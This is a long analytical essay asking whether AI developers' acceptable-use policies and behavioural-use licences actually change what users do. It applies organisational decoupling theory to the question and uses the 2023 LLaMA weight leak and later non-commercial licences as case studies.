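# Do usage policies and restricted licences for AI models constrain behaviour?

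## Usage policies and restricted model licences: what they say and what can back them

Most large AI developers publish a list of things that users may not do with their models, because a language model that can draft a cover letter can also draft a phishing email, and no developer can foresee everything people will try. The list usually counts as a contract. People accept one when they open a ChatGPT account, and many engineers do when they download a model from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models. Whether these rules change what people do with the models is disputed.

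A developer's ability to enforce its terms depends largely on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on servers that belong to the developer or a partner, so the developer can record every request and block customers. An open-weight model is a set of files containing the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who downloads these files can run the model on a private machine, where the developer can't see what it is used for.

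### Three kinds of rule

A usage policy, which many developers call an acceptable use policy or AUP, lists forbidden uses and uses allowed only under certain conditions. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibits customers from using the company's services for "weapons development, procurement, or use", real-money gambling or political campaigning. It allows them to automate high-stakes decisions about housing, jobs or medical care only with human review. The policy binds users through the contract they accept when they sign up. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), for instance, "include our Acceptable Use Policy". The public text does not always contain all the rules. OpenAI grants selected partners exceptions case by case, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows contracts that adjust the restrictions for certain government customers.

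The second instrument is a licence with behavioural-use clauses, which forbid particular uses of a downloadable model. The BigScience (2022) licence for the language model BLOOM has thirteen, including bans on using the model "To defame, disparage or otherwise harass others" and to give medical advice. Anyone who passes the model on must include the same restrictions in the next agreement, so in principle they apply to every copy.

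A research-only licence restricts the purpose of use. Meta's *LLaMA LICENSE AGREEMENT*, released with its LLaMA language model in 2023, granted rights "solely for your non-commercial research purposes". It also banned military use and surveillance, so the categories overlap in practice. They also overlap in Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License*, which covers downloadable weights and incorporates a usage policy by reference. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 restrict no field of use and require little beyond copyright notices.

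### What can stand behind a rule

The first barrier is built into the model during training. Developers filter the training data and train the model to refuse certain requests, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that steers the model towards answers human raters prefer. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) notes that the risks Meta set out to reduce in training Llama 2 correspond to the bans in the model's usage policy. A downloaded model still refuses these requests, but a user who has the weights can train it further until it stops. Researchers have also removed refusals through developers' own fine-tuning services, and cleverly worded prompts can get past them without any training.

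Filters are programs, separate from the model, that screen requests and answers. Anthropic runs some in real time and lets security and life-science researchers apply for adjusted settings. These filters run on the company's servers, but someone who runs downloaded weights on their own computer doesn't have to install any.

Providers can also back their policies by logging use and controlling customers' accounts. Anthropic's Safeguards Team monitors use, and the company may warn customers, slow their access, suspend them or cut them off. OpenAI also monitors use, and it hears appeals. Until autumn 2022, OpenAI required outside developers to register their applications and wait for approval. It then dropped both requirements and turned to automated and manual monitoring.

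Developers of downloadable models can require people to get approval before they download the files. In a statement quoted by the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023), Meta promised access to LLaMA "on a case-by-case basis" to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry. Once approved, however, anyone who downloads the files can pass them on. The site that hosts the files can also remove them, which stops new downloads but doesn't affect existing copies. Klyman cites research that found Hugging Face and GitHub struggling to police thousands of models, each with its own restrictions.

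The last means of enforcement is a lawsuit. To sue, the developer has to learn of the breach, find the user and pay lawyers. Klyman also notes that it is uncertain whether copyright, which these licences rely on, covers model weights.

| Means | Hosted model | Once a user has downloaded the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained-in refusals | Present, though prompts can get round them | Present until someone trains them away |
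| Filters | Run by the developer or its partner | Only if the user installs them |
| Logging | Yes | No |
| Warnings, throttling, account bans | Yes | No |
| Gated download | Not applicable | Too late for that copy |
| Removal by a hosting site | Not applicable | Stops new downloads only |
| Lawsuit | Possible | Possible, if the breach comes to light |

In BigScience's licence, the licensor "reserves the right to restrict (remotely or otherwise) usage of the Model" that breaks the terms. This is an odd right to claim, because the licensor has no way to restrict a copy stored on someone else's computer.

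Many people use open-weight models through a cloud company. This arrangement falls between the two columns because the cloud company can log and filter use, but the developer sees nothing. Klyman found little evidence that cloud companies filter on developers' behalf. Doing so would be awkward, since Amazon's cloud business alone offered models from seven developers, including Amazon itself, whose policies banned substantially different things.

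### Where behavioural-use licensing came from

The RAIL (Responsible AI License) Initiative began in 2019 to promote licences and contracts with use restrictions. Several of its members made the case for these licences and contracts in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022), which they first circulated in 2020 and presented at a conference in 2022.

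Proponents of restricted licences start from how general the technology is. Much the same model architecture, trained on different images, can find cancerous regions in a mammogram, recognise a face, or pick out people from an unmanned vehicle. A researcher who publishes a model can't control which of these it is used for. When these licences were proposed, ethical guidelines were already plentiful (proponents cite a survey of 84), but nobody outside the companies enforced them, and critics had begun to speak of "ethics washing", a show of ethics without the substance. Legislation tends to lag behind the technology. A developer could withhold a model, as OpenAI did when it first released only a small version of GPT-2, but then other researchers lose access. A licence seemed to offer a middle course, letting the developer share the work widely while keeping a legal claim against misuse. It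 also needs no new statute, because intellectual property law already lets owners set conditions.

To show that this was practical, Contractor and colleagues turned existing principles into licence clauses. One principle in the Montreal Declaration on AI ethics is that people should know when an AI system has made a decision affecting them, so the matching clause requires the licensee to disclose this. They also drafted a clause based on a model's technical limits, which bans using a weather model trained on data from the northeastern United States to forecast anywhere else.

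"Licenses are only useful if they are enforced," Contractor and colleagues wrote, and they warned that unenforced ones might make ethics washing worse. They saw vague wording as one obstacle to enforcement. The licence for JSON, a common data format, has long required that the software "be used for Good, not Evil", and most users can persuade themselves that they comply. Money was another obstacle, since a volunteer who catches a large corporation breaking the terms has little recourse. They suggested public lists of violators and free legal help. For models offered through the cloud, they thought ending the service would be easier than suing. That is surely right, but this remedy, the best in the paper, is available only to developers who control access to their models, and they need a licence least.

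The first RAILs covered source code and finished software. BLOOM brought the idea to large language models. The French national research centre, CNRS, reports in *Release of largest trained open-science multilingual language model ever* that the model handles 46 human languages and came out of BigScience, a project that Hugging Face launched and French public bodies supported with time on a state supercomputer. The RAIL Initiative helped write the model's licence. The initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL* then defined a RAIL as a licence that restricts behaviour and requires every onward licence to include at least the same restrictions. An "Open" RAIL is also free of charge and lets users relicense the model on those terms.

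Other licences soon copied the BLOOM terms. RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* extended them to other models, including image generators, in a text that its drafters describe as "almost the same". OECD's *BigCode OpenRAIL-M License Agreement* records that in 2023 the BigCode project based the licence for its code-writing model on that version. Some clauses were still unsettled at that point. When yjernite invited comments for BigScience in *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a researcher in linguistic steganography, the hiding of messages in ordinary-looking prose, objected to the duty to label machine-generated text, saying it affected the entire field.

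### How alike the rules are

Such widespread copying is relevant to a theory from the sociology of organisations, which holds that organisations often adopt rules because having them wins approval, then carry on as before. The theory calls this gap between rules and practice decoupling. It leads to six predictions about AI rules. Prediction 1 is that developers adopt similar restrictions whether or not they can monitor use. If developers adopted restrictions to control use, one would expect them to be less likely to forbid uses they cannot monitor.

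Klyman surveyed the bans that AI developers had in place in April 2024, taking the developers from an existing catalogue of foundation models (large models that others adapt to many tasks). Klyman checked each developer's terms of service, then the licence of its best-known model, then any binding document these referred to. Klyman read the texts line by line, grouped bans only where the wording was nearly identical, and found 127 distinct restrictions across 30 developers. Twelve had released the weights of their main model and eighteen had not.

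Disinformation and harassment were the most common explicit bans, each appearing in 26 of the 30 policies. Child sexual abuse material was explicitly banned in 21 and weapons in only 7. Klyman suggests that the prominence of disinformation may mean political and reputational risk counts for more than harm. That inference is a little hasty, because all 30 policies forbid illegal content, which includes child sexual abuse material.

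Developers with open weights listed 24.5 bans on average, compared with 20 for the rest. Klyman offers three possible reasons. Open developers often reuse the standard RAIL list. Many others have no policy and so drop out of the average. And an open developer often cannot enforce a ban against individuals, so adding one places little burden on it. This last reason is close to what decoupling theory would suggest. But the standard deviations are 13.5 and 15.1 bans, so a gap of 4.5 is weak evidence that open developers forbid more, though it is better evidence that they do not forbid less.

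However, four of the twelve open developers put their bans in terms of service, and it is unclear whether those bans apply to downloaded models. Mistral, a French company, is the clearest case. Klyman counts 38 bans in the terms for its hosted service, but Mistral released the weights of its Mixtral-8x7B model under Apache 2.0 with no use restrictions. In this case, Mistral set rules only where it could monitor use, the opposite of what Prediction 1 would suggest.

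Klyman also calculated the share of the 127 categories on which each pair of developers agreed, meaning that both had the ban or neither did. BigScience, BigCode and Databricks agreed on more than 90 per cent. The developers with long lists of bans, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, agreed with most others on 70 per cent or less. Developers with short lists score high on this measure because they agree on every category that neither bans. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had 6 bans and the American firm Together had 7, so the two would agree on about 90 per cent of categories even if they had no bans in common.

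A later comparison of fewer companies, *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026), collected the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI in November 2025 and sorted them under fifteen headings. All five companies had rules under four of these: illegal activity, incitement to violence or hatred, child safety, and abuse of the platform itself. Anthropic had rules under all fifteen, OpenAI under thirteen and xAI under seven. Only Anthropic and OpenAI forbade weapons development. The headings came from those two companies' own policies, so the count was bound to favour them somewhat, but the gap between them and xAI is too wide for this to be the whole explanation.

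Together, the two studies support about half of Prediction 1. A developer's list of banned uses is no shorter when the developer cannot monitor use, and nearly all the texts share a core of bans. Beyond that core the texts differ considerably, even among the five companies in the later study. All five run hosted services and could monitor them, so something other than the ability to monitor is shaping the lists.

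### Whether the rules do anything

OpenAI describes its policy as a way to "set clear expectations", which is a modest and plausible claim. Klyman observes that most users mean no harm. These users may follow a rule even if nobody enforces it. A written rule also gives a company contractual grounds for closing an account.

The stronger claim is that companies with lawyers will police themselves. Contractor and colleagues expected this because legal departments review the licence of every tool and want to avoid litigation. There are signs of this. The Korean telecoms operator SK Telecom has a compliance page, *BigScience RAIL Guide*, that sets out the BLOOM restrictions and sends staff who plan to build on a language model to the company's open-source office. After OpenAI revised its policy in October 2025, the law firm Baker Donelson advised clients in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* to check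 that they were not marketing AI tools as a source of professional advice. These documents show that lawyers read the terms, but not that any firm gave up a project. Klyman notes that developers who want wide commercial uptake may leave out use restrictions for fear that a cautious legal team will pick another model, which hints indirectly that some firms might give up projects.

However, a firm can publish a policy without spending anything to enforce it, and Klyman suspects that some do so for public relations. Klyman's blog version of *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* reports that in 2023 only 3 of 10 leading developers disclosed how they enforced their rules, and that few people will be paid to enforce a RAIL. Davidson and colleagues share this doubt about enforcement, and argue that the terms move accountability from the company to the user. Meta's LLaMA licence did this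 explicitly by requiring users to cover Meta's losses from claims arising out of their use.

Such a transfer makes some sense for a spammer who knowingly breaks the rule for gain. It makes much less sense for a ban on self-harm content because, as Klyman points out, the person who breaks that rule may be in danger and seeking the model's help.

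## Decoupling theory and the predictions it makes

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, set out the theory of decoupling to explain why organisations keep adding to their formal structure if it doesn't control the work. Sociologists had assumed that organisations write rules and set up departments to coordinate the work, but researchers who observed organisations kept finding that staff broke the rules and managers left decisions unimplemented.

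### How rules come apart from practice

Meyer and Rowan argue that laws, professions and public opinion define what a proper organisation has, such as a personnel department or a safety programme. They call these shared definitions "myths", meaning that people assume the features are useful, whether or not they work. An organisation that adopts these features looks responsible rather than negligent, which brings it money and protects it from blame. One of Meyer and Rowan's examples closely resembles a usage policy. A building needs No Smoking signs, "regardless of their enforcement", to avoid charges of negligence.

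The adopted rules then get in the way of the work. Because they are general, they don't suit every case, so a bus company has to serve a required route even when there are no passengers. Rules from different sources also contradict each other. The organisation could refuse the rules, admit that they don't fit or promise reform, but it would lose some of the approval it wanted by doing any of these. The easier course is decoupling, in which the organisation keeps the rules formally in place but lets the work depart from them.

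Decoupling lasts only if nobody looks too closely, because an inspection would put the gap between formal rules and actual practice on record. Managers therefore hand tasks to professionals, keep goals vague and avoid collecting data on results. Meyer and Rowan say that hospitals, for example, try to ignore their cure rates. Accrediting agencies and boards of trustees cooperate by accepting credentials at face value, because checking them is more trouble. Meyer and Rowan don't regard this as fraud. People inside the organisation often work hard to make things turn out well, and Meyer and Rowan take no position on whether society would be better off with tighter control.

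The theory applies more to some organisations than to others. Where buyers can judge the product, organisations survive by being efficient and gain little from rules adopted for show. Schools and government agencies, whose results are hard to judge, depend much more on appearing to be run properly. AI companies share features of both groups. A customer can find out in minutes whether a model writes good code, but can't tell whether the usage policy has prevented any fraud. Decoupling is therefore more likely in the policy than in the product.

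Meyer and Rowan described a gap between what the rules require and what people do. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call this policy-practice decoupling and argue that there is also a second kind, means-ends decoupling, in which an organisation carries out a rule faithfully but the rule does little for the purpose that justified it. This second kind arises as organisations face growing pressure to be transparent and to do what their policies promise, and many of them comply. For example, an AI developer that never looks for spammers has a policy-practice gap, but one that closes thousands of spam accounts has a means-ends gap if the spammers open new ones within the hour.

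### What researchers found when they measured it

The 1977 paper supported its argument with examples but did not test it. Testing is difficult because an organisation that decouples its rules from its practice has strong reason to hide the difference. Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, were able to measure the difference in share repurchase plans, or buybacks. In these plans, a company's board authorises it to buy a stated number of its own shares. Investors tend to like them, partly because they return cash that managers might otherwise spend on expansion that serves themselves more than shareholders. But the plan sets no date for the purchases, so a company can announce a plan and buy nothing.

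Westphal and Zajac followed 412 large and medium-sized US companies from 1985 to 1991, when big investors were pressing managers to be more accountable. These companies adopted 544 share buyback plans between September 1986 and December 1990, compared with 148 in the previous five years. In an average year, a company with an open plan bought about 9 per cent of the shares available under it. Under their earlier plans, companies had left an average of 57 per cent of the shares unbought.

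Westphal and Zajac expected companies to buy back the least stock where the chief executive had most power over the board, because cash that the company doesn't spend on shares stays under the executive's control. They measured this power with an index that included, for example, the proportion of directors who had joined after the chief executive. The data supported this expectation, but the effect was small. A one-point rise in the index, roughly one standard deviation, was associated with a drop of 0.4 percentage points in the proportion of shares bought each year. Companies also bought less when they shared directors with companies that had left their own plans unfinished, which suggests that boards learn this practice from each other.

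A company may leave a buyback unfinished for an innocent reason, such as a lawsuit or a price war that uses up the cash. Westphal and Zajac reply that such events should be unrelated to who controls the board. David Ikenberry, a finance professor who also studied buybacks, told the University of Illinois News Bureau, in *Study: Some stock repurchase plans just empty promises*, that phantom programmes are rare and that the vast majority are well intentioned. Both could be right if most companies intend to buy when they announce a plan and powerful executives later let it lapse.

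Companies can also benefit from promises they don't keep. *Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (Westphal and Zajac, 1998) examined long-term incentive plans, which tie executives' pay to the company's performance, at more than 400 corporations over ten years. Investors responded favourably even to plans that companies never put into practice, and these symbolic plans made more substantive reforms less likely. Companies granted no shares under 54 per cent of the plans. According to *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* (Westphal and Zajac, 1994), early adopters were more likely to intend to use their plans, while later ones may have wanted the legitimacy that the plans had acquired by then.

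The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is a closer parallel to a usage policy than a buyback plan is, because a buyback plan is a promise about a company's own money, while the programme and a usage policy are both rules that one body writes for others whom it may not be able to watch. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care in October 1989, when the industry's reputation was suffering after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt six codes containing more than a hundred management practices. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members graded their own progress, and the association had expelled nobody for falling short.

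King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with non-members, using the toxic emissions that US factories must report to the Environmental Protection Agency. From 1987 to 1996, their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and calculated how far each facility's emissions differed from the level predicted by its size and industry.

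Dirtier firms were more likely to join Responsible Care. In their main regressions, King and Lenox found that members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for fixed differences between firms, but that test depends on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. Claiming that the programme did harm is therefore risky, but neither method showed members improving faster. Emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, so the total alone could have made Responsible Care look very successful.

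Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, re-examined the question using data on 3,278 plants and a method meant to correct for firms choosing whether to join. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) list both studies among those that found voluntary programmes counterproductive, but note that other researchers believe such programmes cut pollution substantially.

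Companies sometimes keep their commitments to regulate themselves. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep such a commitment when regulators were watching them and their competitors closely, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Perhaps a company that promises under threat only wants the threat to go away, whereas surveillance continues after the promise. Facilities with poor compliance records were the least likely to follow through, so voluntary rules may do little to reform the worst offenders.

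Customers can also monitor compliance. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, found that Chinese firms certified under international management standards chose how far to comply based partly on how closely their customers monitored them and what penalties they expected.

### When a symbolic rule gains force

Even a rule that nobody enforces can acquire legal weight. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, developed this argument from US civil rights law, which forbade employers to discriminate but left it unclear what they had to do to comply. Employers responded with visible measures, such as anti-discrimination policies and internal grievance procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended these to each other until they looked like the normal way to obey the law. Westphal and Zajac recount one of Edelman's cases, in which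 an affirmative action officer at a small liberal arts college issued policy statements that met the legal requirements while keeping discretion over actual hiring.

This process ends with judges, who can rarely see why a manager refused someone a promotion but can easily see whether the company had a grievance procedure. In Edelman's account, courts first mentioned such procedures, then treated them as relevant, and eventually took their existence as evidence of good conduct without asking whether they worked. Edelman called this legal endogeneity, because the organisations that the law is supposed to regulate end up supplying its content. A judge who accepted an AI developer's ban on fraud as proof of reasonable care would be taking the same step, and the ban would help protect the developer in court even if it had stopped no fraud.

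Decoupling can also reverse, which sociologists call recoupling. Tim Hallett (2010), in *The Myth Incarnate*, described an urban elementary school where accountability had been official policy while teachers ran their classrooms much as they liked. When a new principal began to enforce the policy, the teachers reacted with distress and open conflict. András Tilcsik (2010), in *From Ritual to Reality*, found that recoupling happened more slowly in a post-communist government agency. The agency kept a formal budgeting procedure for show and hired specialists to run it. The specialists believed in the procedure, and as they gained influence, the agency began to actually use it to set budgets.

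Responsible Care changed too, making independent certification compulsory in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report saying that the research with Lenox directly helped the programme achieve its promise. The trade association, the American Chemistry Council, reports in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024) that nearly 1,200 member facilities are under third-party audit. Since 2017, by its figures, members' sulphur oxide emissions have fallen by 45 per cent and their hazardous air pollutant emissions have risen by 2 per cent, though more facilities were reporting the latter. The audits have narrowed the gap between policy and practice, but it is much less clear whether they have closed the gap between means and ends.

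A developer's motives for adopting a usage policy therefore don't determine what the policy does ten years later. A team that a company hires to make its policy look credible may start enforcing it.

### Six predictions

Most of the rules that Meyer and Rowan discuss bind the organisation that adopts them, whereas a usage policy binds the developer's customers. For an AI developer, "practice" therefore means what the company does to apply the policy, such as monitoring accounts or suing someone, and the "end" is a change in what users do. With that adjustment, the literature yields six predictions, though some need an extra assumption.

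Prediction 1 is that developers will impose similar restrictions whether or not they monitor use. It follows from Meyer and Rowan's expectation that organisations in the same industry will have similar formal rules, because they take them from the same sources, but will differ in practice. The prediction would be less plausible if developers of open-weight models regularly forbade less than developers of hosted ones, as Mistral did, or if each developer's list of restrictions closely matched what it could check.

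The theory expects decoupled organisations to avoid inspection, so Prediction 2 is that developers check few uses and publish little that would show how often users break the rules. Regularly published estimates of the violation rate would refute it, especially if outside auditors could check them against the logs. A published count of banned accounts would not, because it gives no rate without a total.

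If developers don't look hard for violations, outsiders have to find them. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", and the findings on regulators and customers are consistent with this. So Prediction 3 is that enforcement comes mainly after the press, regulators or business partners expose a violation. A long series of cases in which the developer found the problem itself and acted before anyone complained would be strong evidence against this prediction.

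The study of buybacks suggests that organisations implement the rules that suit the people in charge. Applying this to AI requires assuming that the people who run a developer care more about revenue and competitors than about harm to strangers. If so, developers should enforce commercial clauses more than safety clauses (Prediction 4). A developer that gave up paying customers to enforce safety clauses but ignored commercial breaches would be evidence against this. A fair test also has to account for how easy each breach is to detect, because a rival sells a copied product in public, while a stalker uses the model in private.

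Prediction 5, that developers rewrite or drop a clause when it becomes a burden or stops winning approval, is the furthest from the original theory. Meyer and Rowan's organisations seldom need to rewrite a rule, because ignoring it is easier. Rewriting makes sense when ignoring the rule no longer works, perhaps because a large customer objects to the wording itself. It also makes sense when the audience changes its mind. Kellogg Insight's *(When and How) Do Markets Learn?* (2008) describes how investors' reaction to buyback announcements turned from negative to positive in the mid-1980s as beliefs about good corporate practice changed. A developer that kept a clause and applied it despite serious harm to itself would contradict Prediction 5, but one that kept the clause and ignored it would not.

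Prediction 6 is that even where developers enforce their rules, the harm the rules are meant to prevent does not measurably fall. This is means-ends decoupling applied to AI. A fall in harm after enforcement began, compared with a similar service that did not enforce its rules, would be evidence against the prediction. If nobody can measure the harm, failing to find a fall is only weak support for it.

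Some of the six predictions can fail while others hold. For example, a developer that searches diligently for violations refutes Prediction 2 but may still confirm Prediction 6. The predictions also do not require bad faith. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) draws on 359 interviews in and around 17 multinational corporations and finds that firms under identical pressures decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where firms left the response to local managers without coordinating it, the gap between policy and practice was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unintended.

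### Other explanations for the same facts

Some of these predictions could come true even if decoupling theory were wrong about AI. The most obvious rival explanation is that usage policies do constrain people. If so, developers should look for violations without outside pressure, and harm should fall when they act. This explanation conflicts with most of the six predictions, so it is the easiest to test.

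Decoupling is much harder to separate from managing legal risk. The two overlap, as the No Smoking sign shows. King and Lenox describe membership of Responsible Care as a form of insurance, since a firm accused of negligence could say that it had followed accepted practice. A policy that lawyers write for the courts should change when statutes and rulings do, while one that a company writes for general approval should follow public opinion more closely. The lawyers' policy should also contain terms that shift losses to the user, as Meta's LLaMA licence did. But lawyers follow public opinion too, so many revisions will fit both accounts.

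A third possibility is that the rules separate customers who pay from those who don't. A research-only licence lets academics use a model for free and leaves companies to negotiate a price. Prediction 4 would then come true without any decoupling, because the rule would be working as the developer intended. The telltale sign is that the developer sells a commercial licence to anyone willing to buy one. This explanation works well for commercial clauses but is a poor fit for a ban on harassment, which no developer offers to waive for a fee.

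Finally, a policy may state a norm that well-meaning users follow even when no one checks. King and Lenox took this possibility seriously but found little sign of it in the chemical industry's emissions data. Chemical executives met regularly, and their peers could embarrass them. Someone who downloads a model and runs it at home doesn't face that peer pressure, so the norm is probably weaker there.

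A lack of inspection is as consistent with the norm explanation as it is with decoupling. The two explanations differ on Prediction 6, because a norm that works should at least reduce the harm caused by people who never intended any.

### Why the evidence is lopsided

Violations of usage policies are easier to see than deterrence, because someone who reads a policy and decides not to build a harassment bot leaves no record, while a journalist may expose someone who builds one. Suppose 1,000 people consider a forbidden use, the policy deters 900 of them, and reporters discover 5 of the remaining 100. The public would see the same five violations if only 100 people had considered the use and the policy had deterred nobody.

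This selection problem makes policies look worse than they are, but it can also make them look better, because violations that nobody notices go unrecorded too. A developer that never looks for violations can have a spotless record. The selection problem also makes the evidence for Prediction 3 look stronger than it is. Outsiders seldom hear about it when a developer quietly closes an account, but a ban that follows a newspaper story gets reported. Counting only publicly known bans will therefore overstate how often outside pressure came first.

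King and Lenox avoided much of this difficulty because US law required chemical plants above a certain size to report their emissions every year, whether or not anyone had complained. They thought a study like theirs "would be almost impossible" in many industries. Nobody could compile such a register for downloaded models.

Some evidence depends less on news coverage. Researchers can compare what a developer did before and after it changed a rule, or what people did with similar models under different terms. They can also look at what a developer gave up to keep a clause, since a company that only wanted approval would have little reason to give up much for a rule it could quietly ignore.

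## LLaMA's research-only licence and its successors

Meta announced LLaMA under a research-only licence on 24 February 2023 and lost control of the weights a week later. In July, less than five months after the announcement, it released Llama 2, which companies could build into products. For most of the time between the two releases, anyone with a decent internet connection could get LLaMA, and the licence was the only barrier to companies using it commercially.

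### The leak

Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) says the licence is meant "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse". Meta also wanted researchers without much computing power to be able to study a good language model, so it offered LLaMA in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Researchers applied through a link in the research paper. Industrial laboratories could qualify, so a company could study LLaMA, but it couldn't sell anything it made with the model.

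On 3 March a user of the message board 4chan posted a torrent for LLaMA's weights, which let people download them from one another's computers. Meta had begun taking applications for access only a week earlier, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quotes a Meta spokesperson who conceded that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended the release strategy. Meta was already asking websites to take copies down, and Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, warned users not to upload the weights.

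One of these requests is public. In Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement* (2023), dated 20 March, the contractor OpSec Online asked the code-hosting site GitHub to remove a repository named llama-dl. The contractor had looked at a sample of the repository's forks, the copies that other users make, and believed that most of them infringed too. GitHub applied the notice to the entire network of 403 repositories. The original leak remained available because it was a torrent, which has no host to send a notice to.

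Meta based the notice on copyright, probably because it had few other legal grounds. People who got LLaMA from the torrent had never accepted the licence, so Meta would have struggled to accuse them of breaking it. The copyright claim was also doubtful. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, go further than Klyman and argue that model weights are largely not copyrightable. GitHub removed the repositories without anyone having to settle whether the claim was valid.

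In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023), who led a subcommittee on technology and the law, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the leak, saying that Meta "should have known" the model would spread. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had sent any takedown notices. They also reported that, when asked to write a note from someone posing as a person's son and asking for money, ChatGPT refused and LLaMA complied. This suggests that Meta had trained LLaMA to refuse few requests. If so, the application form was the main safeguard against misuse, and the model leaked after a week.

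### What people built on LLaMA

Ten days after the leak, Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) announced Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA trained on 52,000 instructions and answers generated with an OpenAI model. The training took three hours on eight graphics processors and would cost less than $100 from most cloud providers. The announcement, Stanford CRFM's *Alpaca* (2023), prohibits any commercial use, first because of LLaMA's licence ("we necessarily inherit this decision") and second because the training data came from OpenAI's model.

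Besides adding a notice, Stanford held back Alpaca's weights while it talked to Meta, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Stanford later released a "weight diff", the numerical difference between Alpaca and LLaMA, under a non-commercial licence. The diff is useless to anyone who doesn't already have LLaMA. Vicuna, a version of LLaMA trained on about 70,000 conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT, was also for non-commercial use only, as Ballard Spahr told clients.

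Other developers were less careful. One posted a reproduction of Alpaca on Hugging Face, as a small add-on file for LLaMA, with a description that mentioned no limit on commercial use. Another user, samwit, proposed adding the line "This is a research only non-commercial model" in *Update README.md*. Non-commercial terms often go missing in this way as people build on each other's models.

Programs such as llama.cpp let people run LLaMA at home. By 13 March people had the smallest model working on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer, and on a phone, "albeit glacially slowly", the programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*. The programs contained none of Meta's weights, so the research-only term did not apply to them. But they made the term harder to enforce, because a user who can run the model on a laptop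 doesn't need a cloud company that might ask questions.

### Whether companies stayed away

The licence failed to control access to LLaMA. Direct evidence on whether it kept the model out of commercial products is hard to find, because companies had little reason to announce that they had broken or obeyed the research-only term.

Some evidence suggests that firms with something to lose took the research-only term seriously. A July 2023 alert from Ballard Spahr contrasted LLaMA and Vicuna with OpenAI's service, whose terms let customers use the output commercially. Clients who read it would at least have known which choice carried a legal risk. *Runaway LLaMA* predicted that "bad actors will use the leaked LLaMA" while conscientious researchers respected Meta's rules. Stanford's conduct fits the second half of that prediction, although one would expect a well-known university to respect a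 licence.

In the Llama 2 licence of 18 July 2023, Meta (2023) granted royalty-free rights to use, copy and modify the models and no longer limited them to research. It still forbade some uses, including military ones. Vicuna's developers switched to Llama 2, and version 1.5 of their model carries its licence. Llama 2's popularity with businesses is a further hint that the research-only licence had deterred companies from using the first LLaMA, but Llama 2 was also a better model, which could also explain its popularity.

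The research-only term probably deterred established companies and had almost no effect on anonymous users. This fits poorly with Meta's justification of the licence as a way to prevent misuse, because most spam does not come from companies with legal departments.

### Non-commercial licences with a price list

A restriction that stops mainly companies is less of a problem if the developer's only aim is to get companies to pay. That aim explains several later licences much better than it explains the first LLaMA licence, since Meta's announcement of LLaMA mentioned no paid licence.

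Black Forest Labs, a start-up that makes image generators, lets people download its FLUX [dev] models for free. The *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1* allows hobby projects, research and testing inside companies, but excludes anything that earns revenue or affects end users. It also includes directions for buying a commercial licence. In September 2025, *Overview & Pricing* (2025) listed the price as $999 a month for up to 100,000 images and one cent for each further image, so a business that made 250,000 images in a month would have paid $2,499. The commercial licence was sold online on standard terms, as one would expect from the pricing explanation.

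Black Forest Labs requires both free and paying users to run a filter against unlawful content or review images before sharing them, but only paying customers have to tell the company anything about their use. Its *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* (2026) require them to report figures such as the number of images they generate, and let the company make them install tracking software. The free licence forbids surveillance, military use and non-consensual intimate images, but doesn't require users to report anything. The company can therefore find out how much its customers owe, but it has no comparable way to find out whether a free user is making fake nudes.

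The company controls the first download. The European Open Source AI Index's *FLUX* lists FLUX.2 [dev], from November 2025, as a gated model on Hugging Face. But the current free licence lets people pass on copies for non-commercial purposes if they include the terms, so others can get the model without going through the gate, just as people could get LLaMA without filling in Meta's application form.

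Mistral has been more open about its commercial motives. When Mistral AI (2024) introduced a licence that barred commercial use of its code-writing model Codestral, it said it was happy to see partners build "high-margin products" with its models but that this sometimes failed to contribute to Mistral's own success. The announcement doesn't mention misuse. A later research licence from Mistral AI was stricter and limited even the use of the model's outputs to research.

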